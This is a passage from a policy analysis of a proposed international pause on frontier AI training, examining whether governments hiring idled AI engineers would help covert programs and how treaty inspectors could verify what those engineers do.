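The draft's technical body may authorize runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, medicine, self-driving vehicles and other work that its director considers safe. A defense ministry could apply, but the United States and China can each veto an authorization, so its country's main rival would have to accept the project. A military laboratory would face the same limits as a company, but the draft permits lighter checks at sensitive sites, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and they concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement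 look unfair.

A full exemption for defense work would matter far more than lighter checks. If a pause exempted that work while defense agencies hired the idled engineers, frontier training would move into government. Argonne's planned Solstice computer could pass the draft's cap within hours, but a government also needs people who can run such a machine, and hiring the engineers would provide them.

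### Drift from permitted work

A permitted project could drift into forbidden research without anyone deciding to cheat. Suppose an agency tells a team to adapt a model for a classified network that has too few chips, and the team finds a way to train with less computing power that would also work for any other model. The draft encourages research on particular applications and forbids research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, but the same discovery can fall into both categories. The team's managers would probably reward the result, and because the project is secret, few outsiders would be in a position to ask whether it was legal.

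Permitted work would also keep some of the engineers' skills fresh. They could choose data, test architectures and debug training code in runs below 10²² FLOP without anyone's approval. They would get much less practice at keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, so this work would preserve research skills better than infrastructure skills.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how far small experiments could improve the methods themselves. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the computation for all the models its researchers had trained and to record the capacity of their hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible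 under various caps.

About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible under either a limit of eight H100 chips or a limit on total computation equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, which is 1/250 of the level at which the draft requires approval. The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, twice Barnett's limit.

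Some innovations need a lot of hardware but hardly any computation. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations used negligible computation, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only short tests. An agency with a legal, declared data center would have plenty of chips for such tests, though inspectors might notice the tests.

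Barnett's figures probably understate how much computation research needs. They come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether an idea still helps in a large model. They also exclude post-training and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The computation used per innovation also grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. But these researchers had plenty of chips, and people working under a cap would presumably learn to do more with fewer.

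Small experiments can also make a valuable innovation look modest, so a team that obeyed the limits might discard its best idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the value of some innovations depends on the size of the model. Developers who kept building larger models became tens of thousands of times more efficient through better algorithms, while small developers gained much less.

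*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives more credit to what algorithms can do without more computing. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while a Llama 3.1 model that performed about as well or worse took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are right, the company proved its methods in a run three times the size of the draft's cap, so the example is weak evidence of what a team could achieve with small runs alone.

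As a rough calculation, suppose all innovations mattered equally and half of them continued during a pause. The computation needed for a given capability would then fall by a factor of about 1.7 each year instead of 3, and by about 16 over five years. That assumes the whole field's research effort continued on the permitted half. A few hundred engineers in defense agencies couldn't come close to that effort unless AI did most of the research.

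Defense agencies would be most tempted to shift hired engineers into exempted or covert work near the end of a fixed-term pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers confident that an agreement will lapse could spend the remaining time preparing for larger efforts. The agencies would have the same incentive.

### What a covert program needs

A government that had decided to cheat would need people, chips, methods and secrecy. Absorption supplies some of these much better than others.

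| Input | What absorption supplies | What the government would still need |
|---|---|---|
| People | Engineers who have run very large training, already vetted and on the payroll | Enough of them willing to break the agreement |
| Chips | None directly, though some jobs are close to large computers | Computing power that inspectors don't monitor |
| Methods | What the engineers know and remember | Code, training data and records, which belong to the companies |
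| Secrecy | Staff with clearances who are used to not discussing their work | A way to stop all of them from reporting it |

Secrecy is the most ambiguous of the four, because hiring more engineers would give a secret program more skill but also more potential whistleblowers. A defense agency already has closed buildings, separate networks and penalties for leaks, none of which an AI company can match. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat and, according to American officials, Iran's SPND show why a state might want weapons experts inside such an organization. But many AI engineers worry about the technology they build, and one who took a government job to help enforce a pause might be the first to report a violation.

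The most detailed public estimates of hidden chips come from work on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The proposal calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause, Semafor reported. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. An interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a similar figure and concludes that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

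That reassurance depends on the open projects continuing to advance. Plan A lets supervised development continue for several years before it stops. Under a complete halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the open projects would make no progress, and a slow covert program would eventually pass them.

The remaining 1.5% could also be a lot of chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the proposal, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project. If they could all work together at the speed assumed earlier, they would reach the draft's cap in 11 minutes. The estimate is for a scenario that starts in 2029 and depends on how many chips the world has by then. Even so, a good tracking system could leave a covert program with enough chips to break a low cap, though far fewer than the open companies have for experiments.

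### How much would hiring add?

No one has publicly established how much a chip shortage slows AI research, as Scher acknowledges. A simple model shows why this matters for a covert program. Suppose a government could find 100 experienced engineers for the program without absorption and 300 with it. Let the program's speed be proportional to Wᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where W is the research workforce, including AI systems counted as the number of engineers they could replace, and C is the number of chips. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is high if progress depends mainly on the workforce and low if it depends mainly on chips.

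If a project would last five years with 100 engineers, the table shows how long it would last with 300 engineers and the same chips.

| | AI does almost none of the research | AI does the work of 1,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| People are the main limit (*a* = 0.8) | 2.1 years | 4.4 years |
| Chips are the main limit (*a* = 0.2) | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |

Tripling the human staff more than halves the time if people are scarce and AI does little. In the other three cases it saves between two months and a year. All the inputs are assumptions, but the pattern would be similar with other plausible numbers. As AI takes on more of the research, the right-hand column is becoming more realistic. AI researchers also run on chips, so a chip shortage would slow a program more if it relied on them.

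The formula leaves out the possibility that a program might fail altogether if nobody in it had ever managed a very large training run. The first few dozen experts could therefore be worth much more than the next 200. The United States and China could probably find those few dozen with or without a hiring program. A smaller country might not, so hiring idled engineers could determine whether it could run a covert program at all.

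Hiring idled engineers therefore seems likely to add only modestly to the ability of the United States or China to cheat on an agreement, and less as AI improves. It would add more if the agreement came soon and left many chips untracked.

### Would the engineers be safer elsewhere?

Leaving the engineers alone is also risky. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, warns that even a few researchers who moved to a country outside the agreement could disproportionately help that country's AI program. The team proposes funded placements in safer research, which would also make former AI developers more expensive for such a country to hire.

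Such placements needn't be in defense. The argument for them, like the case against absorption, assumes that a small number of experts makes a large difference. If chips are the real limit, engineers do little harm by moving to a country with hardly any chips or by joining a military that has to account for all of its chips. Both moves are dangerous if people are the limit. An engineer in a major power's defense laboratory would usually have much better access to a large computer than one in a small country that the agreement had cut off from new chips.

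A second defense of absorption is that a government determined to cheat could recruit the engineers at any time, since it knows who they are and most would still live in the country. On this view, hiring them early only saves time. That time could be valuable, though, because clearances are usually slow and a team that has stayed together can start sooner than one that has scattered.

Early hiring would also make a later change of plan less visible. The draft provides for monitoring where former frontier researchers work. If 200 of them left their jobs in one month, foreign governments would have a good chance of finding out. But if they already worked for an intelligence agency, reassigning them might leave no public trace. The recall argument is therefore stronger for engineers at AI companies than for those at intelligence agencies.

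The best reply to critics of absorption is that inspectors could monitor a thousand engineers at ten declared employers more easily than a thousand freelancers. Scher distinguishes between organizations that declare themselves and accept auditors, and unknown projects that intelligence agencies must first find. But the reply assumes that the employers let inspectors in. Civilian testing centers and AI companies on government contracts could do so fairly easily. The NSA would be much more reluctant, and the draft itself would give inspectors less access there. So where the engineers work may matter more than whether the government pays them.

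### Why rivals might suspect even innocent hiring

Suppose the United States hires 300 training specialists for secret work in the first year of a pause. Some look for hidden Chinese data centers, and others fix flaws in encryption. Chinese intelligence learns that the specialists have gone to Fort Meade but not what they do there, so it can't easily tell them from a team preparing for breakout.

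News that the United States has hired a secret team should worry China less if an honest government would often do the same. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 10% chance that the United States is preparing to break out, and that a government with such plans would hire a secret team 90% of the time. If an honest government would also do so 60% of the time, because it needs the staff for legitimate work, the news raises their suspicion only to 14%. If an honest government would do so just 20% of the time, because it could have used civilian employers, their suspicion rises to 33%. The hiring would be much less alarming if every party had agreed to it in advance than if a rival discovered it.

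Real analysts would have other evidence, and they might start out far more suspicious. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume the other is hiding chips, and they think this mistrust could undermine the agreement. A secret team of training specialists would seem to confirm that suspicion, since hidden chips are useless without people to run them.

China would naturally respond by building its own team. American officials would then see Chinese engineers entering military institutes and conclude that their own team had been a wise precaution. Each government could honestly describe its hiring as defensive. This could end in a scenario the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes, in which a state learns that a rival is rushing to build superintelligence, doubts that anyone can stop it, and abandons the agreement to join the race.

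*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains in economic terms why such fears can reinforce themselves. In its model of two rival powers, both can gain by keeping a pause, provided that each can detect and respond to a secret advance in time. But a race is also a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race does best to race as well. The two sides' beliefs about each other can therefore determine whether they pause or race, even if neither wanted a race.

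The time available to respond shrinks during the pause. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a leader that has stopped would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but fewer than six after two years, because its computing power keeps growing in the model. Monitoring must then become more intensive and expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The draft would let the United States and China limit chip production, which would make the response time shrink considerably more slowly.

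Gan's model doesn't include hiring decisions, but a ready-made team would plausibly also shorten the response time by speeding up a country's own research. Rivals would then have to watch that country more closely or accept a greater risk of learning about a breakout too late.

The draft's withdrawal rules give rivals another reason for suspicion. A country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its larger chip clusters abroad or disable them. A country that complied would leave with its engineers but without the machines they need, so a reserve team would be most useful to a government that expected to ignore the rules or expected its rival to ignore them.

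Finke recommends only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. With so little warning, a country that already had a team would have a real advantage over one that first had to find its former engineers and persuade them to come back. A shorter notice period would therefore give every party more reason to keep such a team and to worry about everyone else's.

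## Could other countries check what the hired engineers were doing?

Other countries could check the engineers' work fairly well at a civilian testing center or an open laboratory, but badly at an intelligence agency. Foreign inspectors there might confirm that a known computer was not training a large model, but they would have little chance of learning what a particular engineer worked on. The best remedy is probably for governments to agree in advance which jobs former training staff may take.

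The draft treaty relies first on counting and monitoring chips. Articles IX and X add checks on people, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls personnel-based verification. These checks work because large groups struggle to keep secrets.

### Whistleblowers

An insider could reveal almost any violation, including hidden chips, a forbidden training run or a false declaration. Article X protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith. It cancels any contract term that forbids such reports and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

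Both rewards and refuge have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. A 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology.

A government that was cheating would watch its staff's phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that its length wouldn't reveal who had talked. There, employees could read their employer's declarations about their work on a screen nobody else could see, then tell the inspectors whether the declarations were true.

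The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 members, the chance of at least one report that year is 95%, but with 30 members it is only 26%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the figures fall to 26% and 3%. A government can make a report less likely by keeping the team small and choosing loyal people.

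The draft could also deter whistleblowers, because it requires the treaty's technical body to protect their identities but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. An American who reported an American agency would have to assume that the US government would read the report, and in a team of 30 the details might identify the author. Withholding reports from the accused government could fix this.

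### Interviews and polygraphs

Interviews can expose hidden work even when the engineers don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors can separately ask ten engineers how their team spent the past year and check whether the answers roughly match. Article IX would let American and Chinese officials question people who used to do restricted research or now work in a neighboring field. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview.

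Chemical weapons inspectors already have a similar right. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they may interview anyone who works at a facility, but only with representatives of the host government present. Those representatives may object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists, the team submits the question to the government in writing and can record any refusal in its report. These rules may be enough to establish what a factory makes, but an NSA engineer is unlikely to admit to a treaty violation with an NSA official in the room.

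Polygraphs would add little. Scher suggests sponsoring research into lie detection and using it as an extra layer of screening, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for this purpose. If 10 of 1,000 engineers worked on a covert program, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones would flag 8 guilty people and 99 innocent ones. Scher argues that even a weak signal could show where to investigate further. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. CIA and NSA staff already have to take polygraphs, so their employers would know who passes easily.

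### Jobs and whereabouts

The draft also provides for monitoring the employment of former restricted researchers. An online version, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, adds their "whereabouts". Such records could show, for example, that 40 pretraining engineers had joined one employer in the same month, or that several had disappeared from professional life. Inspectors could start with the published lists of model contributors, though these are incomplete.

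Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow as a precedent. The precedent is loose because the center kept in touch with former weapons scientists who wanted its grants, but it did not track unwilling ones.

A job record shows where someone works but not what they do, so a rival country couldn't use it to resolve doubts about specialists at Fort Meade. Some intelligence officers also work under cover, so their public job records are false for reasons unrelated to AI.

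### Resident auditors and national intelligence

An auditor who worked inside an organization every day could compare its code, meetings and staff with what it had declared. The American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors are only a partial precedent, because they work for the same government that licenses the plants, while the draft's auditors would come from the United States and China.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer match. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked what came out of the gates but did not roam inside. That worked because missiles are large, but a trained AI model can leave a building on a portable drive. An AI auditor would have to inspect code inside the building, which is the kind of access a secret agency is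 least likely to allow.

National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and look for undeclared sites without the other country's permission. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have accepted some of this monitoring. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. But a government may be unable to convince others of a violation without revealing evidence that could expose its source. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering intelligence on work inside military facilities may not be feasible.

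### How researchers rate these checks

Scher catalogs 28 possible measures in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgment of costs and benefits. The eight that address covert projects are, from highest rank to lowest, whistleblowers, intelligence on known targets, intelligence to find unknown targets, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, polygraphs, and sting operations.

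Of 12 measures for checking organizations that declare themselves, automated review of their code comes first and resident auditors come second. Controlled workplaces, where staff work in secure rooms without personal devices, come last. Intelligence agencies already have such rooms, but they use them to keep outsiders from learning what the staff do.

The NSA has features of both groups, because its existence is public but it could hide a project inside its own buildings. Inspectors would therefore need the measures for declared organizations, and other countries would also need those for covert projects.

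Scher concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem. A country could use their chips to test new training methods and to run AI models that do the research. If those models did most of the research, there would be few scientists to interview or recruit as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect some human witnesses to remain, such as managers, construction workers and chip suppliers.

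Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. The technical layers use security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. All three need years of development or new equipment. The layers based on people are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering, which could start quickly. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so little of it applies to a small team improving training methods on eight chips.

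Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think whistleblowing can help in fairly open settings, such as university research in a free country, but not in militaries or secret government projects. A state can let only loyal people learn of a violation, and can threaten their families. The second view is more convincing for an intelligence agency. It is also compatible with Scher and Thiergart's ranking of these methods, since even the best available way to find a covert project may work poorly.

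### Secrecy law

An engineer at the NSA who reported a violation to foreign inspectors would probably be committing a crime. US law punishes the unauthorized disclosure of classified information about codebreaking with up to ten years in prison. Employees can lawfully report a concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. But if the president had ordered the violation and the committees knew, the engineer could lawfully report it only to people who had already accepted it. Britain and China are no more lenient. British intelligence staff can't defend a leak on public interest grounds, and China can impose the death penalty for the most serious espionage.

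The draft would forbid prosecuting a whistleblower who acted in good faith, so each country would have to change its secrecy laws. Congress seems very unlikely to give intelligence staff a general right to talk to Chinese officials, but it might accept a short list of facts that anyone could report, such as the date, place and size of a forbidden training run. The model's purpose and training data would stay secret. Baker and colleagues propose limits of this kind, which both governments would agree on beforehand.

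### Closed sites

A country that suspected a particular building could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that may not have been declared. The draft treaty requires the host to open the site within 24 hours and allows officials to search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But each inspection first needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own agencies.

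The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. When one member requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it, and the suspected state has no right to refuse, according to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*. But no country has ever requested one, Scher reports. One reason may be that a request amounts to a public accusation.

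An agency's refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret because the agency may have legitimate secrets to protect. An agency hiding only its codebreaking methods would keep inspectors out just as firmly as one hiding a training run. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected him. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons he had seemed to be hiding.

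### Managed access

Managed access is a compromise in which inspectors see enough to check one claim while the host hides everything else. At a chemical site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps something hidden, it must try to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. Rules from the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security limit a challenge inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

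Logging off computers works in chemical inspections because inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance without learning much else. In an AI inspection, the evidence is on the computers, so an agency that logged them all off would hide what the inspectors had come to check.

In a version for an NSA data center, the agency might declare the building and the number of chips in it. Inspectors would count the chips in racks they chose, with screens and labels covered. Sealed meters would record how much power the chips used. Software that both governments had examined would then check the training code in a jointly guarded room and report only whether the code broke the rules.

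Physical inspection is realistic. Harack and colleagues think a person walking through a data center would learn little of military value, and they advise governments to keep AI computers away from weapons and other sensitive equipment to make such visits possible. Checking the software is much harder, because inspectors must know that the code they were shown is the code that ran. Harack and colleagues think rules on data center computing could become verifiable after a few years of serious effort. In the first year of a pause, inspectors at a secret site would probably have to rely on counting chips and reading meters.

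Even perfect managed access would let inspectors check only a computer, not the people who use it. A state can easily show inspectors what one team does, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists. Managed access also couldn't show that the agency had no second data center, or that an engineer who adapted models in one building didn't design forbidden ones in another.

### Conditions on hiring

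Because inspectors would see little inside a secret agency, an agreement could restrict who goes to work there. Governments could set any or all of five conditions on hiring idled engineers.

Hiring the engineers only for unclassified posts would remove most of the conflict with secrecy law and let them talk to inspectors. It would also rule out most of the 250 to 800 possible posts in secret work.

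Each government could declare a list of the former training staff it employed and where they worked. The draft would give both major powers a copy. Rivals could check the list against the published names of model contributors. But foreign recruiters could also use it to find people, as could assassins like those who killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

A country could promise to keep the engineers off large clusters. Inspectors could check this more easily than most promises about people, since monitored data centers can keep records of who uses them. It would stop engineers from practicing large training runs, but it wouldn't stop research on a few chips or work on a cluster that inspectors didn't know about.

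A government could assign the engineers to the verification body, where they would inspect other countries' laboratories. This is the public job that most needs their experience. But they would also learn what inspectors tend to miss, which could later help them hide secret AI work. A government could reduce that risk by barring them from such work for several years after they leave the verification body.

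The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes publicly funded placements in safer research for former AI developers. If universities and nonprofits ran the placements and published the results, foreign governments could follow the work without sending an inspector. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, excluding shares, 300 placements would cost about $143 million a year. The engineers could still resign, so the placements would have to be attractive enough to keep them.

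The table applies these conditions to one engineer at each of three American employers: Argonne National Laboratory, the NSA, and CAISI, which is the government's center for testing AI models.

| Condition | Argonne | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified post only | Easy, since most research there is open | Rules out nearly all the suitable work | Easy for most tests |
| Name on a declared list | Easy to check | Shows the employer but not the task | Easy to check |
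| No access to large clusters | Checkable, but removes a main attraction of the job | Checkable only at declared computers | Costs little, since the center has few chips |
| Assignment to the verification body | Possible as a loan of staff | Credible only if the engineer leaves the agency | A natural fit |
| Funded placement | Could be at the laboratory itself | Would replace the job | Could be alongside the center's work |

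The Argonne engineer could talk freely to inspectors but would work near a planned machine with 100,000 chips, so the cluster condition matters most there. If that condition made the job pointless, the laboratory could let the engineer use monitored chips for training runs that inspectors had approved.

CAISI is the easiest employer for other countries to inspect, because its work is mostly unclassified and it has little computing power. Inspectors would still have to protect the AI companies' commercial secrets, for example by asking only questions agreed in advance.

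None of the conditions works well at the NSA unless the engineer gives up secret work. Limiting the number of engineers in secret posts might be more realistic. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could start by exempting a small number of sites or computing tasks from inspection, and negotiators could exempt a small number of people in the same way. Each side might place up to 50 named engineers in secret posts without explaining what they did.

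Other countries could check that limit by confirming where the rest of the engineers work. If 1,500 engineers were on the list and inspectors met 1,450 of them in open jobs each year, a secret team could include no more than 50 from the list. But an engineer could hold an open job and do secret work on the side, and a government could train new people or use AI to replace the listed engineers it lacked. The method would help most at the start of a pause, when the known experts are hardest to replace, and would become less useful every year.

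### Privacy, repression and cost

These checks would intrude on people who had broken no law. An engineer who trained a model in 2025, when that was legal, might have to report every new job and answer foreign officials' questions for decades. Governments could limit this by covering only people who had worked on training runs above the treaty's cap and by dropping them after, say, five years without such work. By then their knowledge would be less current. But these limits would leave out younger researchers who learned the same skills later.

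A more serious objection, which Scher raises, is that governments could misuse verification for political repression and surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. A state that already restricts AI researchers' travel could use the treaty to justify taking more passports. Scher suggests, among other safeguards, having an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants, and using automated code review that reports only possible violations. These safeguards limit what foreign inspectors can do, but they hardly restrain a government that wants to watch its own citizens. Whistleblower channels carry the least risk of abuse, which is another reason to set them up before any tracking of researchers.

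The cost would be modest by comparison. Suppose two inspectors interviewed each of 3,000 engineers twice a year, and each interview took both inspectors a full day, including preparation. That would take 12,000 working days a year, or about 55 full-time inspectors. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per government post, they would cost about $19 million a year. Resident auditors and monitoring equipment would cost more. Any inspectors who had trained large models would also come from the same small group of experts the agencies wanted to hire.
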